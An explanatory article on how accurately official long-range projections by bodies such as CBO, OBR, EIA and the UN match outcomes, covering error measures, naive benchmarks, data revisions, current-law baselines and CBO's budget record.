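# The accuracy of long-range official projections and its lessons for AI forecasts

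## What official projections are and how accuracy is measured

Official projections are estimates by government agencies and international bodies of how quantities such as tax revenue, energy use or population will develop over the coming years or decades. Legislatures use them to set taxes and spending, and ministries and companies use them to plan. Agencies have published them regularly for decades, so anyone can now compare many of the older ones with what happened. Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do have a much shorter record, so the record of official projections is a natural place to look for guidance on how far to trust long-range forecasts.

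Five bodies have especially well-documented records. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes ten-year projections of the federal budget and the economy, most recently in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government created in 2010, publishes five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances twice a year, most recently in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). It also publishes a separate report on fiscal pressures over the next 50 years. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects American energy production, use and prices, and its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) runs to 2050. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, describes several possible paths for the world's energy system to mid-century in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The November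 2026 edition has five, according to Beer's *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (2026). The UN Population Division projects the population of 237 countries and areas to 2100. The 2024 edition of these projections, the 28th, drew on 1,910 censuses, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

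### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

A projection is a calculation of what will happen if stated assumptions hold, while a forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen. For example, EIA's 2026 outlook projects that battery electric vehicles will make up about 40 to 46 percent of light-duty vehicles on American roads in 2050 if the federal tailpipe standards for model years 2027 and later stay in force. Without those standards, the projected share is about 18 percent. An analyst who thought repeal likely might forecast a share close to 18 percent without contradicting either projection.

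The higher range includes EIA's baseline. A baseline is the main projection that analysts compare policies against, and it often assumes that current law stays in force. Energy agencies have usually called theirs the reference case, but EIA renamed its own the "Counterfactual Baseline" in 2026 and warned readers against treating it as the most likely case. The 18 percent figure comes from a side case, which is a run of the same model with one or more assumptions changed. The 2026 outlook is a vintage, meaning one dated edition of a projection that an agency publishes repeatedly. A projection's forecast horizon is the time between making it and the date it describes. The outlook came out in April 2026, so the horizon for its 2050 figures is about 24 years.

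A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. A scenario for electric cars in 2050 might combine cheap batteries, expensive oil and strict clean-air rules. The IEA separates exploratory scenarios, which set starting conditions and work out what follows, from normative ones, which start from a goal and map a way to reach it. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* has two main exploratory scenarios, one based on current policies and one on stated policies, and a normative scenario that reaches net zero emissions by 2050. Scoring the net-zero scenario against outcomes would make little sense, because missing the goal would not show that the modellers miscalculated.

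Agencies use these words loosely. EIA calls all 11 of its cases scenarios. OBR calls its central numbers forecasts, but its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) makes clear that they depend on the government's stated policy and on the absence of shocks, and that later policy changes are "the rule rather than the exception". *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) likewise describes CBO's product as a "current-law forecast". By the definitions above, both OBR's and CBO's numbers are closer to projections.

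It is fair to score a projection even when the agency disclaims any prediction, as EIA does by presenting its outlook as a tool for studying alternative futures. Strictly speaking, a conditional statement fails only when its conditions held and the outcome still differed, and over 20 years the conditions never all hold. But people who plan by a baseline need to know how far outcomes usually stray from it, whatever the cause. Agencies can also separate some of the causes afterwards. OBR's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* splits each miss in the public finances into changes in statistical classification, later policy changes (which need their own scoring rules), errors inherited from the economic forecast, and a remainder that must come from OBR's own fiscal models and judgements and is the only part that counts directly against them.

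### Measures of error

For a quantity such as revenue or population, the usual starting point is the percentage error:

error = 100 × (projection − outcome) / outcome

A positive error means that the projection was too high. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a study of world population projections, follows this convention and expresses errors as proportions. Budget analysts also need percentages, because a $5 billion error mattered more in 1992 than in 2014. Growth rates and interest rates are already percentages, so CBO (2023) subtracts the outcome from the projection and reports the error in percentage points. In January 2017, for example, CBO projected real economic growth (growth after removing inflation) of 2.3 percent for 2017 and 2.0 percent for 2018, an average of 2.2 percent. Actual growth was 2.2 percent and then 2.9 percent, an average of 2.6 percent,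 so the error was −0.4 percentage points, almost all of it from the second year.

CBO then summarises a series of *n* errors, e₁ to eₙ, in four ways:

- Average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Average absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- Root mean square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]
- Two-thirds spread = the highest error minus the lowest, after removing the highest sixth and the lowest sixth of all the errors

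Suppose an agency made these three projections:

| Projection | Outcome | Error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | +2.0 |
| 110 | 112 | −1.8 |
| 120 | 100 | +20.0 |

The average error is (2.0 − 1.8 + 20.0) / 3, or 6.7 percent, so the projections were too high on average. Ignoring the signs gives an average absolute error of 7.9 percent. To find the root mean square error, we square the three errors, which gives about 4, 3 and 400, then take the square root of their mean, about 136, to get 11.7 percent. Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight, so this measure suits a user for whom one error of 20 percent does more harm than ten errors of 2 percent.

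The mean square error, before taking the root, equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their own average. In the example, the mean square error of 136 is the sum of 46 from the upward bias and 90 from scatter. An agency that knew the bias would persist could remove the first part by lowering every projection by a constant percentage, but the scatter would remain.

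Three errors are too few for a two-thirds spread. With twelve errors, an analyst drops the two highest and the two lowest and takes the range of the other eight. If the twelve were −6, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20, the spread would run from −3 to 3, a width of 6. The error of 20 would not affect the spread, but it would dominate the root mean square error.

An average error near zero is weak evidence of accuracy, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. CBO's two-year forecasts of real growth from 1980 to 2021 had an average error of almost exactly zero, but their average miss, ignoring direction, was 1.0 percentage point, and their root mean square error was 1.3 points. A well-made forecast also need not have an average error of zero. CBO and OBR aim for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, whereas the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has lately published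 the single most likely outcome. When the risks lie mostly on one side of that type of forecast, outcomes will on average fall on that side of it.

Errors can also cancel out within a single figure. UK government borrowing in the 2024-25 financial year was £152 billion. In March 2024, one year ahead, the OBR had forecast £87 billion. Its July 2020 scenario, from early in the Covid pandemic, was closer, at £116 billion, because two large errors mostly offset each other. It underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, largely because it did not include the inflation that later raised both. Scoring only the borrowing total would wrongly rank the 2020 scenario above the 2024 forecast.

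Errors at different horizons should be averaged separately. Later vintages are often more accurate. CBO (2026) found that updated versions of the June 2024 and January 2025 projections of federal revenue in 2025 were 6 percent and 4 percent too low, respectively. But errors are not always larger at longer horizons. CBO's forecasts of average consumer price inflation had a root mean square error of 0.6 percentage points over five years and 1.1 over two, because short-term swings are often harder to anticipate than the trend. For the interest rate on three-month government debt, the error was larger over five years (1.6 points) than over two (1.2 points).

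All these measures apply to forecasts of a single number. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome. It needs to be tested for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

### Naive benchmarks and skill

An average absolute error of 5 percent would be poor for next year's national population and superb for the oil price in ten years. Error measures therefore say little until the analyst knows how hard the quantity was to project. A naive benchmark supplies that knowledge. It is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "same growth rate", that a projection should beat. Skill measures by how much:

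skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of the naive benchmark)

Both errors must use the same measure, over the same dates and horizons. A skill of 1 means the projections were perfect, 0 means they were no more accurate than the rule, and a negative value means they were less accurate. Suppose the last known value in the example above was 100, and a "no change" rule projected 100 each time. Its errors would be +2.0, −10.7 and 0 percent, for an average absolute error of 4.3 percent. The agency's average was 7.9 percent, so its skill is 1 − 7.9/4.3, or about −0.9, although two of its three projections were within about 2 percent of the outcome.

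The National Research Council applied this test to country population projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made from the 1970s to the 1990s. At a horizon of 20 years, the projections had about a third of the absolute error of a rule that held population constant. They had about two-thirds of the error of a rule that held each country's growth rate constant, a skill of roughly 35 percent. The choice of rule matters a great deal because populations were growing nearly everywhere, which made the constant-population rule easy to beat.

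Those ratios are corrected for a difference in starting data. The simulated rules started from population figures that the UN had revised by 1998, while the agencies had only the estimates available at the time. Without the correction, the average 20-year error is 12.2 percent for the agencies and 14.5 percent for constant growth, which reduces the skill to 16 percent. Without it, the naive rule is also more accurate at five years, with an average error of 2.6 percent against the agencies' 4.8 percent, largely because the agencies' estimates of the starting population were off by 3.3 percent. The corrected comparison is better for judging the agencies' methods, but planners who had to rely on the published totals were exposed to the whole error.

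CBO compares its forecasts with those of the President's administration and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. It finds that its own are about as accurate as the consensus and at least as accurate as the administration's. But the same recessions and price shocks surprise all of these forecasters, so they tend to make their large errors in the same years, and one can match the others without having any skill.

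### Overlapping vintages

Long records of projections contain less evidence than they appear to, because successive projections cover many of the same years. Suppose an agency published a ten-year projection every year from 1996 to 2015. By the end of 2025, an analyst could compare 200 projected values with outcomes, but those values would cover only 29 calendar years, 1997 to 2025. Consecutive projections share nine of their ten years, and no more than two of the twenty, such as those from 1996 and 2006, can be chosen without any overlap. The ten projections published from 1998 to 2007 all cover 2008, so a failure to foresee that year's recession would be counted ten times.

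To estimate roughly how much information this loses, we can treat each ten-year error as the sum of ten independent yearly surprises of the same typical size. The errors of two vintages *k* years apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/10, for *k* below 10. Under that assumption, the average error of all twenty vintages is about as informative as the average of 2.4 independent ones. Publishing twice a year would double the number of vintages but add almost no information.

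The OBR publishes forecasts twice a year and notes that it therefore makes about ten forecasts of each year; for 2015-16 it made eleven. When it reviewed its whole record in August 2023, it had 27 forecasts to assess over 13 years, long enough for only two five-year periods that don't overlap. The pandemic and the 2022 energy price shock both came near the end of those 13 years.

The same caution applies when successive projections miss in the same direction. CBO's five-year forecasts of the three-month interest rate, made from 1983 to 2018, were 1.2 percentage points too high on average, and the Blue Chip consensus was 1.3 points too high. That might reflect a habit of expecting rates to return to earlier levels. It might also reflect a single unexpected development, the decades-long fall in interest rates, counted once in each of the 36 forecasts. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective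 2025* (2026) reports that successive editions of the outlook overestimated the country's total energy use, partly because of events that affected many editions, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. It also reports that the baseline leaves out future efficiency laws, which would contribute to the error in any period. A recurring cause like this is a better reason to expect the next projection to miss in the same direction than the number of past projections that did.

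### Outcomes that change

The outcome figures used to judge projections also change. National statistics are estimates, and statistical offices revise them for years as late surveys arrive and methods change. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2016) called the data of the day "a relatively early draft of economic history" and warned that forecasts which looked accurate might not look so after revision. In the worked example, if the statistical office later raised the third outcome from 100 to 108, the error for that outcome would fall from 20 to 11 percent and the average absolute error from 7.9 to 5.0 percent, even though the projections had not changed.

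Some revisions change what a statistic measures. European accounting rules of 2010 reclassified research and development spending from a cost of production to an investment, which raised measured GDP. After major changes of this kind, the OBR restates its old forecasts so that they use the same definitions as the outcome data. When an entirely new item enters the accounts, the OBR assumes it would have forecast that item correctly, because otherwise it would have to invent a forecast. Nobody can observe potential output, the level of production an economy can sustain, so forecasts of it can't be checked against an actual figure.

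The measured accuracy of a population projection can depend heavily on which data it is compared with. The National Research Council found that the World Bank's 1983 estimates of countries' starting populations differed from the UN's 1998 figures by 3.4 percent on average. They also differed by 2.6 percent from the UN's estimates at about the same time, so much of the apparent error may have been disagreement between the two agencies about the present. Poor data can also make projections look more accurate than they are. In countries without a census in the 1990s, 30-year projections were only 3.2 percent too high on average, compared with 7.1 percent in countries with one, perhaps because no new count had forced a revision. But their absolute errors were larger, at 21 percent compared with 15 percent.

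An evaluator therefore has to choose a vintage of the data as well as a vintage of the projection. CBO uses the latest available figures, which come closest to the truth but also reflect changes in method that forecasters could not have known about. OBR lists the exact releases it uses, so another analyst can repeat the calculation and redo it when the figures change. Its 2026 evaluation uses the economic data released on 12 February and the public finance data released on 23 April.

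## Projections that assume current law

Evaluators must also decide how to account for changes in the law. CBO's budget baseline projects what revenue, spending and debt would be if the laws in force on a given date stayed in force. Congress then changes those laws, and the outcome reflects the new ones. A projection can therefore be far from the outcome even if the analysts made only small errors, or close to it because the effects of new laws offset large errors.

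### Why CBO assumes that laws stay the same

Federal law requires CBO's baseline to assume current law. The U.S. Code, in *The baseline*, defines the baseline as a projection "based on laws enacted through the applicable date", a rule that goes back to the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985. The rule is meant to give Congress a fixed point for measuring the cost of a bill. Suppose revenue under current law would be $100 billion and a bill would cut it by $10 billion. Against a current-law baseline, the bill costs $10 billion. If CBO instead gave the bill an even chance of passing and set the baseline at $95 billion, passing it would appear to cost only $5 billion, and rejecting it would appear to raise $5 billion, even though revenue would stay at $100 billion. Anderson (2001), CBO's deputy director, testified to the Senate Budget Committee in *The Budget and Economic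 Outlook* that any attempt to build in future laws would make the baseline less useful for measuring their effects.

"Current law" still needs some interpretation. Congress funds defence, education and many other activities one year at a time, so for later years there is no law to project. The 1985 act tells CBO to take the current year's funding and raise it with inflation. Under the rules that CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* set out in January 2001, most long-standing benefit programmes continued in the baseline after their expiry dates, but most expiring tax breaks did not, even when Congress had routinely extended them. (Expiring tax credits cause similar trouble in energy projections.)

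Under an agreement with the budget committees, CBO includes a change by the President's administration in its baseline only after a clear, official and public step. Once an agency formally proposes a regulation, CBO typically counts part of its effect, based on the probability of adoption, which is often 50 percent (CBO 2025). The baseline therefore includes a little forecasting of policy.

### The surplus projected in January 2001

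The federal government ran a surplus of $236 billion in fiscal year 2000, which ended on 30 September. In January 2001, CBO projected that surpluses would grow every year and total $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. By 2006 they would be large enough to pay off all the public debt available for redemption. After 2008 the government's accumulated funds would exceed its remaining debt.

A year later, CBO (2002) had cut the ten-year surplus to $1.6 trillion, and it attributed about 60 percent of the decline to new laws, including the tax cuts of June 2001. In May 2011, with the last of the ten years still an estimate, CBO (2011) put the total at a deficit of $6.2 trillion. Its accounts for the whole swing of $11.8 trillion are as follows:

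| Ten-year total, 2002 to 2011 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | 5,610 |
| Later laws: lower revenue | −2,808 |
| Later laws: higher spending, excluding interest | −4,337 |
| Later laws: interest on the added debt | −1,375 |
| Economic and technical changes: revenue | −3,412 |
| Economic and technical changes: spending | +83 |
| Resulting deficit | −6,239 |

Legislation accounts for $8.5 trillion, or 72 percent, of the gap. The largest items were spending that Congress approves each year, which includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the 2001 tax act, which reduced revenue by $1.2 trillion. Errors by CBO's analysts account for the other $3.3 trillion, or 28 percent, nearly all of it in revenue.

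CBO's ten-year table combines the economic and technical changes. *The Impact of Major Legislation on Budget Deficits* (Labonte and Hanna 2010), a Congressional Research Service report, uses CBO's data to separate them for 2001 to 2009. It attributes $5.4 trillion of the gap in those years to legislation, $0.3 trillion to the economy and $1.9 trillion to technical changes, or roughly 70, 5 and 25 percent. Technical changes are everything left over after new laws and revisions to the economic forecast, such as changes in how many people claim a benefit or how much tax a given national income yields.

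Five percent seems very low for a period with two recessions. One reason is that GDP in 2009 was still fairly close to the level CBO had projected in 2001. Another is that CBO classifies some effects of economic conditions, such as swings in taxable capital gains, as technical changes. The technical total also includes $291 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies the government took over in 2008. Labonte and Hanna suggest that the $291 billion could equally count as a policy change.

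The table also doesn't cleanly separate legislation from error. CBO enters each law at its estimated cost around the time of enactment and never corrects the entry. The table lists the bank rescue of 2008, the Troubled Asset Relief Program, at $189 billion. By March 2011 CBO expected the programme to cost $19 billion, but it recorded the saving as a technical change, so the total for legislation still includes about $170 billion that the government never lost. CBO probably underestimated the cost of some other laws. Labonte (2006), in *The Federal Budget*, found that revenue from 2002 to 2006 fell short even after allowing for the estimated cost of the tax cuts, which suggests that the cuts cost more than CBO had estimated. CBO calls the table "only a very rough approximation".

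The January 2001 projection was also extreme. Labonte chose it as a benchmark because CBO's projected ten-year surpluses peaked in that edition, and he points out that the results partly depend on this choice. Although the projection is useful for studying how a conditional projection fails, it is a poor guide to the size of CBO's usual errors.

### The customs duties of 2025

Congress made most of the policy changes in 2001, but the President made the largest one in 2025. CBO based its January 2025 projection on the tariffs in place on 17 January, three days before Donald Trump took office, and assumed they would continue. The new administration began raising tariffs in February, and customs duties for fiscal year 2025 came to $195 billion. CBO (2026) gives the January projection as $76 billion, but its tables assign that figure to the June 2024 projection and imply about $81 billion for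 January. Either figure is less than half of what the government collected. CBO's past projections of customs duties had missed by 8 or 9 percent on average.

CBO removes the estimated effects of later laws before it calculates its errors, but it does not remove the effects of executive action, because they are often hard to separate from everything else. The tariffs therefore count as a projection error, although CBO had never tried to predict them. To show how much they matter, CBO repeated the calculation without customs duties:

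| Projection for fiscal year 2025 | Error with duties (billions of dollars) | Error without duties (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, projected June 2024 | −334 | −216 |
| Revenue, projected January 2025 | −203 | −89 |
| Deficit, projected June 2024 | +214 | +95 |
| Deficit, projected January 2025 | +101 | −13 |

A positive deficit error means that CBO projected too large a deficit. Excluding duties reduces the January revenue error from 4 percent to 2 percent and almost eliminates the deficit error. The small deficit error makes the projection look more accurate than it was, because CBO underestimated the remaining revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

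Leaving out duties is also a crude correction, because the figures still include the effects of tariffs on other taxes, for instance through changes in company profits. They still include the effects of other executive actions too, such as the restrictions on immigration, which probably lowered income and payroll tax revenue.

### Two ways of scoring

The simplest score is the raw error, the published projection minus the outcome. CBO's usual method first updates the projection for laws passed since publication:

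adjusted error = (projection + estimated effects of later laws) − outcome

In the 2001 case, the raw error is $11.8 trillion and the adjusted error is $3.3 trillion. The difference is starkest for 2007. CBO projected a surplus of $573 billion, but the government ran a deficit of $161 billion. Later laws account for $723 billion of that gap, which leaves an adjusted error of $11 billion.

Adjusting a projection for later legislation can increase its measured error. In January 2025 CBO projected revenue of $5,163 billion for the year, and the government collected $5,235 billion, an error of −$72 billion, or about −1.4 percent. Laws passed later in the year reduced expected revenue by about $131 billion, and CBO's adjustment for them increases the error to −$203 billion, or −3.9 percent. The original projection was close to actual revenue partly because new tax cuts lowered revenue while new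 tariffs raised it.

The raw error is useful to people who plan using the baseline. It requires no judgement about causes, and any reader can check it. But it cannot show whether CBO's analysts understood the economy and the tax system, because it combines their mistakes with the effects of later policy decisions that they were legally required to ignore.

The adjusted error comes closer to measuring the analysts' work, but it depends on estimates of each law's effects by CBO and the congressional staff who estimate tax bills. If they misjudge a law's cost, the mistake appears as a projection error. For most laws nobody can learn the true cost, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the law.

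The adjusted error also treats every law as independent of the economy. Congress passed the stimulus acts of 2008 and 2009 and the bank rescue in response to a recession and a financial crisis that CBO had not foreseen in 2001. CBO's table lists at least $850 billion of their cost under legislation. An evaluator measuring the full error from failing to foresee the crisis would move much of that sum to the economic column.

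### Whether a change in law excuses the miss

CBO's defenders can put their case in three premises:

1. CBO projected a surplus of $5.6 trillion on the condition that the laws of January 2001 stayed in force.
2. Congress changed those laws.
3. An outcome cannot refute a conditional projection when its condition failed.

The deficit of $6.2 trillion therefore does not refute the projection. But CBO's accounts suggest that most of the projected surplus would not have appeared even if Congress had done nothing. Subtracting the economic and technical changes from that surplus leaves about $2.3 trillion. On those figures, the budget would have been slightly in deficit in 2002 and 2003 and roughly balanced in 2009, even without new laws.

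Commentators have used similar figures to support opposite conclusions. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called the 2001 projections "simply wrong" and pointed to more than $3.2 trillion of economic and technical changes. *How Projected Surpluses Became Deficits*, published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research institute, used earlier CBO figures that implied a ten-year deficit of $3.8 trillion, and stressed that such changes explained less than a quarter of the deterioration. The two claims are compatible. The $3.3 trillion of economic and technical changes in CBO's later table is 28 percent of the swing from surplus to deficit, which is relevant to who caused the deficits, and 59 percent of the surplus that CBO had projected, which is relevant to how good the projection was.

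One objection to the defence is that people read baselines as forecasts, whatever CBO intends. In April 2001 Lansing (2001), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wrote in *Uncertainties in Projecting Federal Budget Surpluses* that according to CBO's baseline the government "will accumulate $5.6 trillion in total surpluses", leaving out the condition that current law stays the same. CBO had stated that condition plainly. Its January report said that the baseline was not "realistic", because policies would change, and the Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2001) repeated within days that it was not a prediction. But CBO's report also called the budget outlook "bright", which probably encouraged readers to expect the surpluses. CBO's calculation isn't wrong because people misread it, but the raw error still measures a real harm to those who relied on the baseline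 as a forecast, and the defence does not remove that harm.

The other, more serious objection is that some changes in law are predictable in direction. In 2001 CBO wrote that current policies "will almost certainly change" and noted that the candidates in the 2000 elections had debated how to use the surpluses. According to Labonte, many analysts also criticised the inflation rule for annually approved spending because it would have consistently underestimated that spending in the past. Congress had repeatedly overridden scheduled cuts in payments to doctors under Medicare, the health programme for older people, yet the January 2012 baseline had to assume that a 27 percent cut would take effect that March.

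The tariffs of 2025 were also foreseeable. Fortune (2025) reported that CBO had estimated in December 2024 that a general tariff of 10 percent, with 60 percent on Chinese goods, would reduce deficits by $2.7 trillion over ten years. CBO included none of these tariffs in its baseline a month later. After the tariffs began, it still assumed no further changes. In August 2025, it left out even an increase scheduled for the following week, according to MNI (2025), a financial news service.

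However, a forecast based on a predictable direction can still be wrong. CBO's February 2026 projection assumed that the new tariffs would last. On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled that the administration lacked authority for many of its tariffs, and in August CBO estimated that the year's duties would come in $250 billion below the February projection, as Fortune (2026) reported. A year earlier, CBO had assumed no new tariffs and projected too little revenue.

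The best answer to this objection is to publish a side case along with the baseline. CBO (2012) estimated that if Congress cancelled the cut in doctors' payments, stopped the automatic spending cuts and made other expected changes, deficits from 2013 to 2022 would average 5.4 percent of GDP, compared with 1.5 percent in the baseline. Before the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *CBO's New Projections Show $1 Trillion Less in Tariff Savings*, likewise projected that debt in 2035 would be 122 percent of GDP if the tariffs stood and 127 percent if the Court struck them down. Congress needs one neutral baseline for estimating what bills would cost, though parties still dispute which baseline to use. Users who treat that baseline as a prediction without adding a forecast of policy are making their own error, not repeating one of CBO's.

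### Projections that change what they predict

Lawmakers read CBO's projections and may change the law because of them. In January 2001, CBO reported that many lawmakers wanted to reserve the Social Security surplus for paying down debt and treated the rest, $3.1 trillion over ten years, as the limit for new tax cuts and spending. If the projected surplus encouraged Congress to cut taxes, the projection helped cause the deficits that followed. How much it contributed is unclear, since politicians were already arguing over the surplus during the 2000 campaign.

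A warning can lead to an error in the opposite direction if it prompts lawmakers to act. In the same report, CBO projected that spending on Medicare, Social Security and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, would grow from 7.5 percent of GDP in 1999 to 16.7 percent in 2040, and that debt would become unsustainable if policy did not change. If Congress acts in time, an evaluator in 2040 who looks only at the raw error will conclude that CBO was far too pessimistic.

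In August 2012, the law scheduled large tax increases and automatic spending cuts for January 2013. CBO (2012) followed its usual practice of assuming that such changes would take effect, and projected a recession in 2013. In the first days of January, Congress cancelled most of the tax increases and postponed the spending cuts, and no recession came.

Calling this a heeded warning implies both that the scheduled measures would have caused a recession and that Congress acted because of the projection. The projection's accuracy depends only on the first claim, because CBO could have been right about the recession even if Congress acted for other reasons, and wrong even if its projection persuaded Congress to act.

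Nobody can observe the economy of 2013 with the scheduled measures in force, but some evidence would help to distinguish a correct warning that people heeded from a mistaken one. The most useful evidence is a projection, published with the warning, of what would happen if people acted on it. If the outcome matches that projection, the model has passed a test that it could have failed. If the economy does much better than that projection, the warning probably exaggerated the danger too. Where no such projection exists, an analyst can rerun the original model with the policies that governments actually adopted, provided that nobody has since adjusted the model to fit the result.

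A policy cannot have caused an improvement that began before anyone expected the policy. Comparing governments that acted with those that did not gives stronger evidence, though this is rarely possible for a national budget. If an agency warned fifty states about their pension funds and twenty acted, the other thirty would show whether the danger was real, as long as the two groups started in similar condition.

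Without evidence of this kind, an evaluator should count the warning as neither a success nor a failure, because a forecaster can claim that "the warning worked" after any predicted disaster that doesn't happen.

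## The record of budget projections

The 2001 surplus and the 2025 tariffs were unusual cases. CBO's regular evaluations, which use the adjusted error, also cover ordinary years.

### How errors grow with the horizon

CBO (2023) evaluated the projections of federal spending, or outlays, that it made each spring from 1984 to 2021. It scored them for the budget year (which usually begins several months after publication), the sixth year and the eleventh year, counting the year of publication as the first. The evaluation has 37 results for the budget year and 33 for the sixth year, but only 16 for the eleventh, because CBO's spring projections did not reach that far until 1996.

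CBO overestimated total outlays about three-quarters of the time in both the budget year and the sixth year. All 16 projections for the eleventh year were too high, over half of them by more than 10 percent. The average absolute errors for the main categories of spending, from projections made since 1992, were as follows:

| Category | Budget year (percent) | Sixth year (percent) | Eleventh year (percent) |
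|---|---|---|---|
| Spending approved each year | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Social Security | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Medicare | 3.5 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Medicaid | 3.8 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
| Other benefits and programmes | 7.8 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Net interest | 8.9 | 58.1 | 106.4 |

Errors grow mainly because a wrong growth rate compounds. If analysts overestimate a programme's annual growth by 1.5 percentage points, their projection will be roughly 15 percent too high after ten years, close to the average error for Medicare. Growth in Medicare spending slowed sharply from 1996 to 2002, and CBO took several years to accept that the slowdown was more than temporary. The same delay occurred around the 2007 to 2009 recession.

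The row for other benefits and programmes does not follow the pattern because it includes bank rescues and unemployment benefits, which can swing widely within a year of a crisis. This made the budget year harder to project than the sixth. The eleventh-year results come only from 2006 to 2021, while the budget-year results in the table start in 1993, so some of the increase from left to right may reflect an unusual period rather than a longer horizon.

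### The interest-rate error

Net interest is what the government pays on its debt minus the interest it receives. It made up only 9 percent of outlays from 1993 to 2021, but it strongly affected the eleventh-year errors. In March 2011, CBO projected that the interest rate on ten-year government debt would average 4.8 percent from 2011 to 2021, but it averaged 2.1 percent. CBO's projection of net interest in 2021, adjusted for later laws, was more than $940 billion, and the government paid about $350 billion. That $590 billion difference alone would make a projection of that year's total outlays almost 9 percent too high.

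Interest rates had been falling since the early 1980s. CBO lists several possible reasons beyond lower inflation, including an ageing population, slower economic growth, greater inequality and more saving in emerging economies. Forecasters underestimated how far and for how long these forces would push rates down. Of CBO's 34 five-year forecasts of the ten-year rate made from 1984 to 2017, 31 were too high. In March 2011 the rate was about 3.4 percent, so a forecast of no change would have missed the average for the following decade by 1.3 percentage points, half of CBO's error.

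The same error can recur in projections for decades. Suppose an agency always expects the interest rate to return to 5 percent within five years, because it averaged 5 percent in the past. If the rate instead falls to 4 percent, then 3, then 2, the agency's successive errors are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. Each new projection starts from the latest data but repeats the error because it keeps the same assumption about where rates will settle.

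Averaging many vintages does little to remove an error of this kind. If every error has the same variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then for *n* projections:

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

The average of 16 independent errors (ρ = 0) is typically a quarter the size of a single error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is typically still 90 percent the size of a single error, and adding more projections could not bring it below 89 percent.

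CBO's net interest projections for the eleventh year had an average error of 106 percent and a root mean square error of 113 percent. The upward bias shared by the projections therefore accounts for 88 percent of the mean square error (106² / 113²), and scatter around that bias accounts for the other 12 percent.

Subtracting CBO's average past error from each new projection would have backfired after the pandemic. According to the House Budget Committee (2026), CBO expected in January 2021 that the ten-year rate would be 2.5 percent in 2026, but its latest projection put the figure at 4.1 percent. Subtracting the historical average error of 0.9 points would have lowered the 2021 projection to 1.6 percent and made the apparent miss larger. A bias correction works only while the cause of the bias persists, and in 2021 the long fall in rates was about to end.

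### Why Social Security was easier

Social Security, the public pension and disability programme, is the largest item in the federal budget, and CBO projected its spending well. The average error was 0.2 percent in the budget year and 2.9 percent in the eleventh year. People who join or leave the programme each year are a small share of beneficiaries, so the total changes slowly. The law also sets each worker's initial benefit by a formula based on past earnings.

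The main source of error in Social Security projections is the annual increase in benefits to match inflation. In 2004 CBO projected an increase of 2.2 percent for 2009, but the actual increase was 5.8 percent. In 2011 it projected 2.3 percent for 2021, but the actual increase was 1.3 percent. Over the decades, inflation was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than CBO expected, so these errors partly cancelled out. By the same calculation as for interest, bias accounts for only about a quarter of the mean square error in the eleventh year. Projections for any one year could still be several percent wrong.

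### Revenues, deficits and debt

Revenue is harder to project than spending in the short run. CBO reports an average absolute error of 6 percent for budget-year revenue from 1983 to 2024, compared with 3 percent for outlays. Its projections of payroll taxes, which depend on wages, were typically off by 3 percent. Its projections of corporate income taxes were typically off by 18 percent, and the projection for 2009, when profits collapsed, was 119 percent too high.

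Budget-year revenue projections were too high about as often as they were too low, but projections for later years have tended to be too high. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* gives average errors of 1.2 percent for the budget year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year. A deficit projection can be nearly right even when revenue and spending are both overestimated. In its 2019 evaluation of deficits and debt, CBO found that revenue and spending errors tended to offset each other in sixth-year projections for 2009 to 2018, but to reinforce each other in those for 1989 to 2002.

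CBO expresses deficit errors as a share of GDP, because a percentage error becomes meaningless when the deficit is close to zero. The 2019 evaluation gives these average absolute errors:

| | Budget year (percent of GDP) | Sixth year (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Debt | 1.7 | 7.1 |

Debt errors are larger than deficit errors because debt accumulates the errors in each year's deficit. If the typical deficit error rises steadily from 1 to 2 percent of GDP over five years, five independent errors would combine to about 3.5 percent, while five in the same direction would add up to 7.5 percent. The recorded debt error of 7.1 percent suggests that CBO's deficit errors usually run in the same direction for several years.

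The direction of the debt error is less certain. In 2019, CBO found that its sixth-year debt projections had been too low by an average of 0.6 percent of GDP, but CBO (2024), using projections up to 2023, found that its longer-term debt projections had tended to be too high. That 0.6 percent average is much smaller than the typical miss of 7.1 percent, so a few more results can easily reverse its sign.

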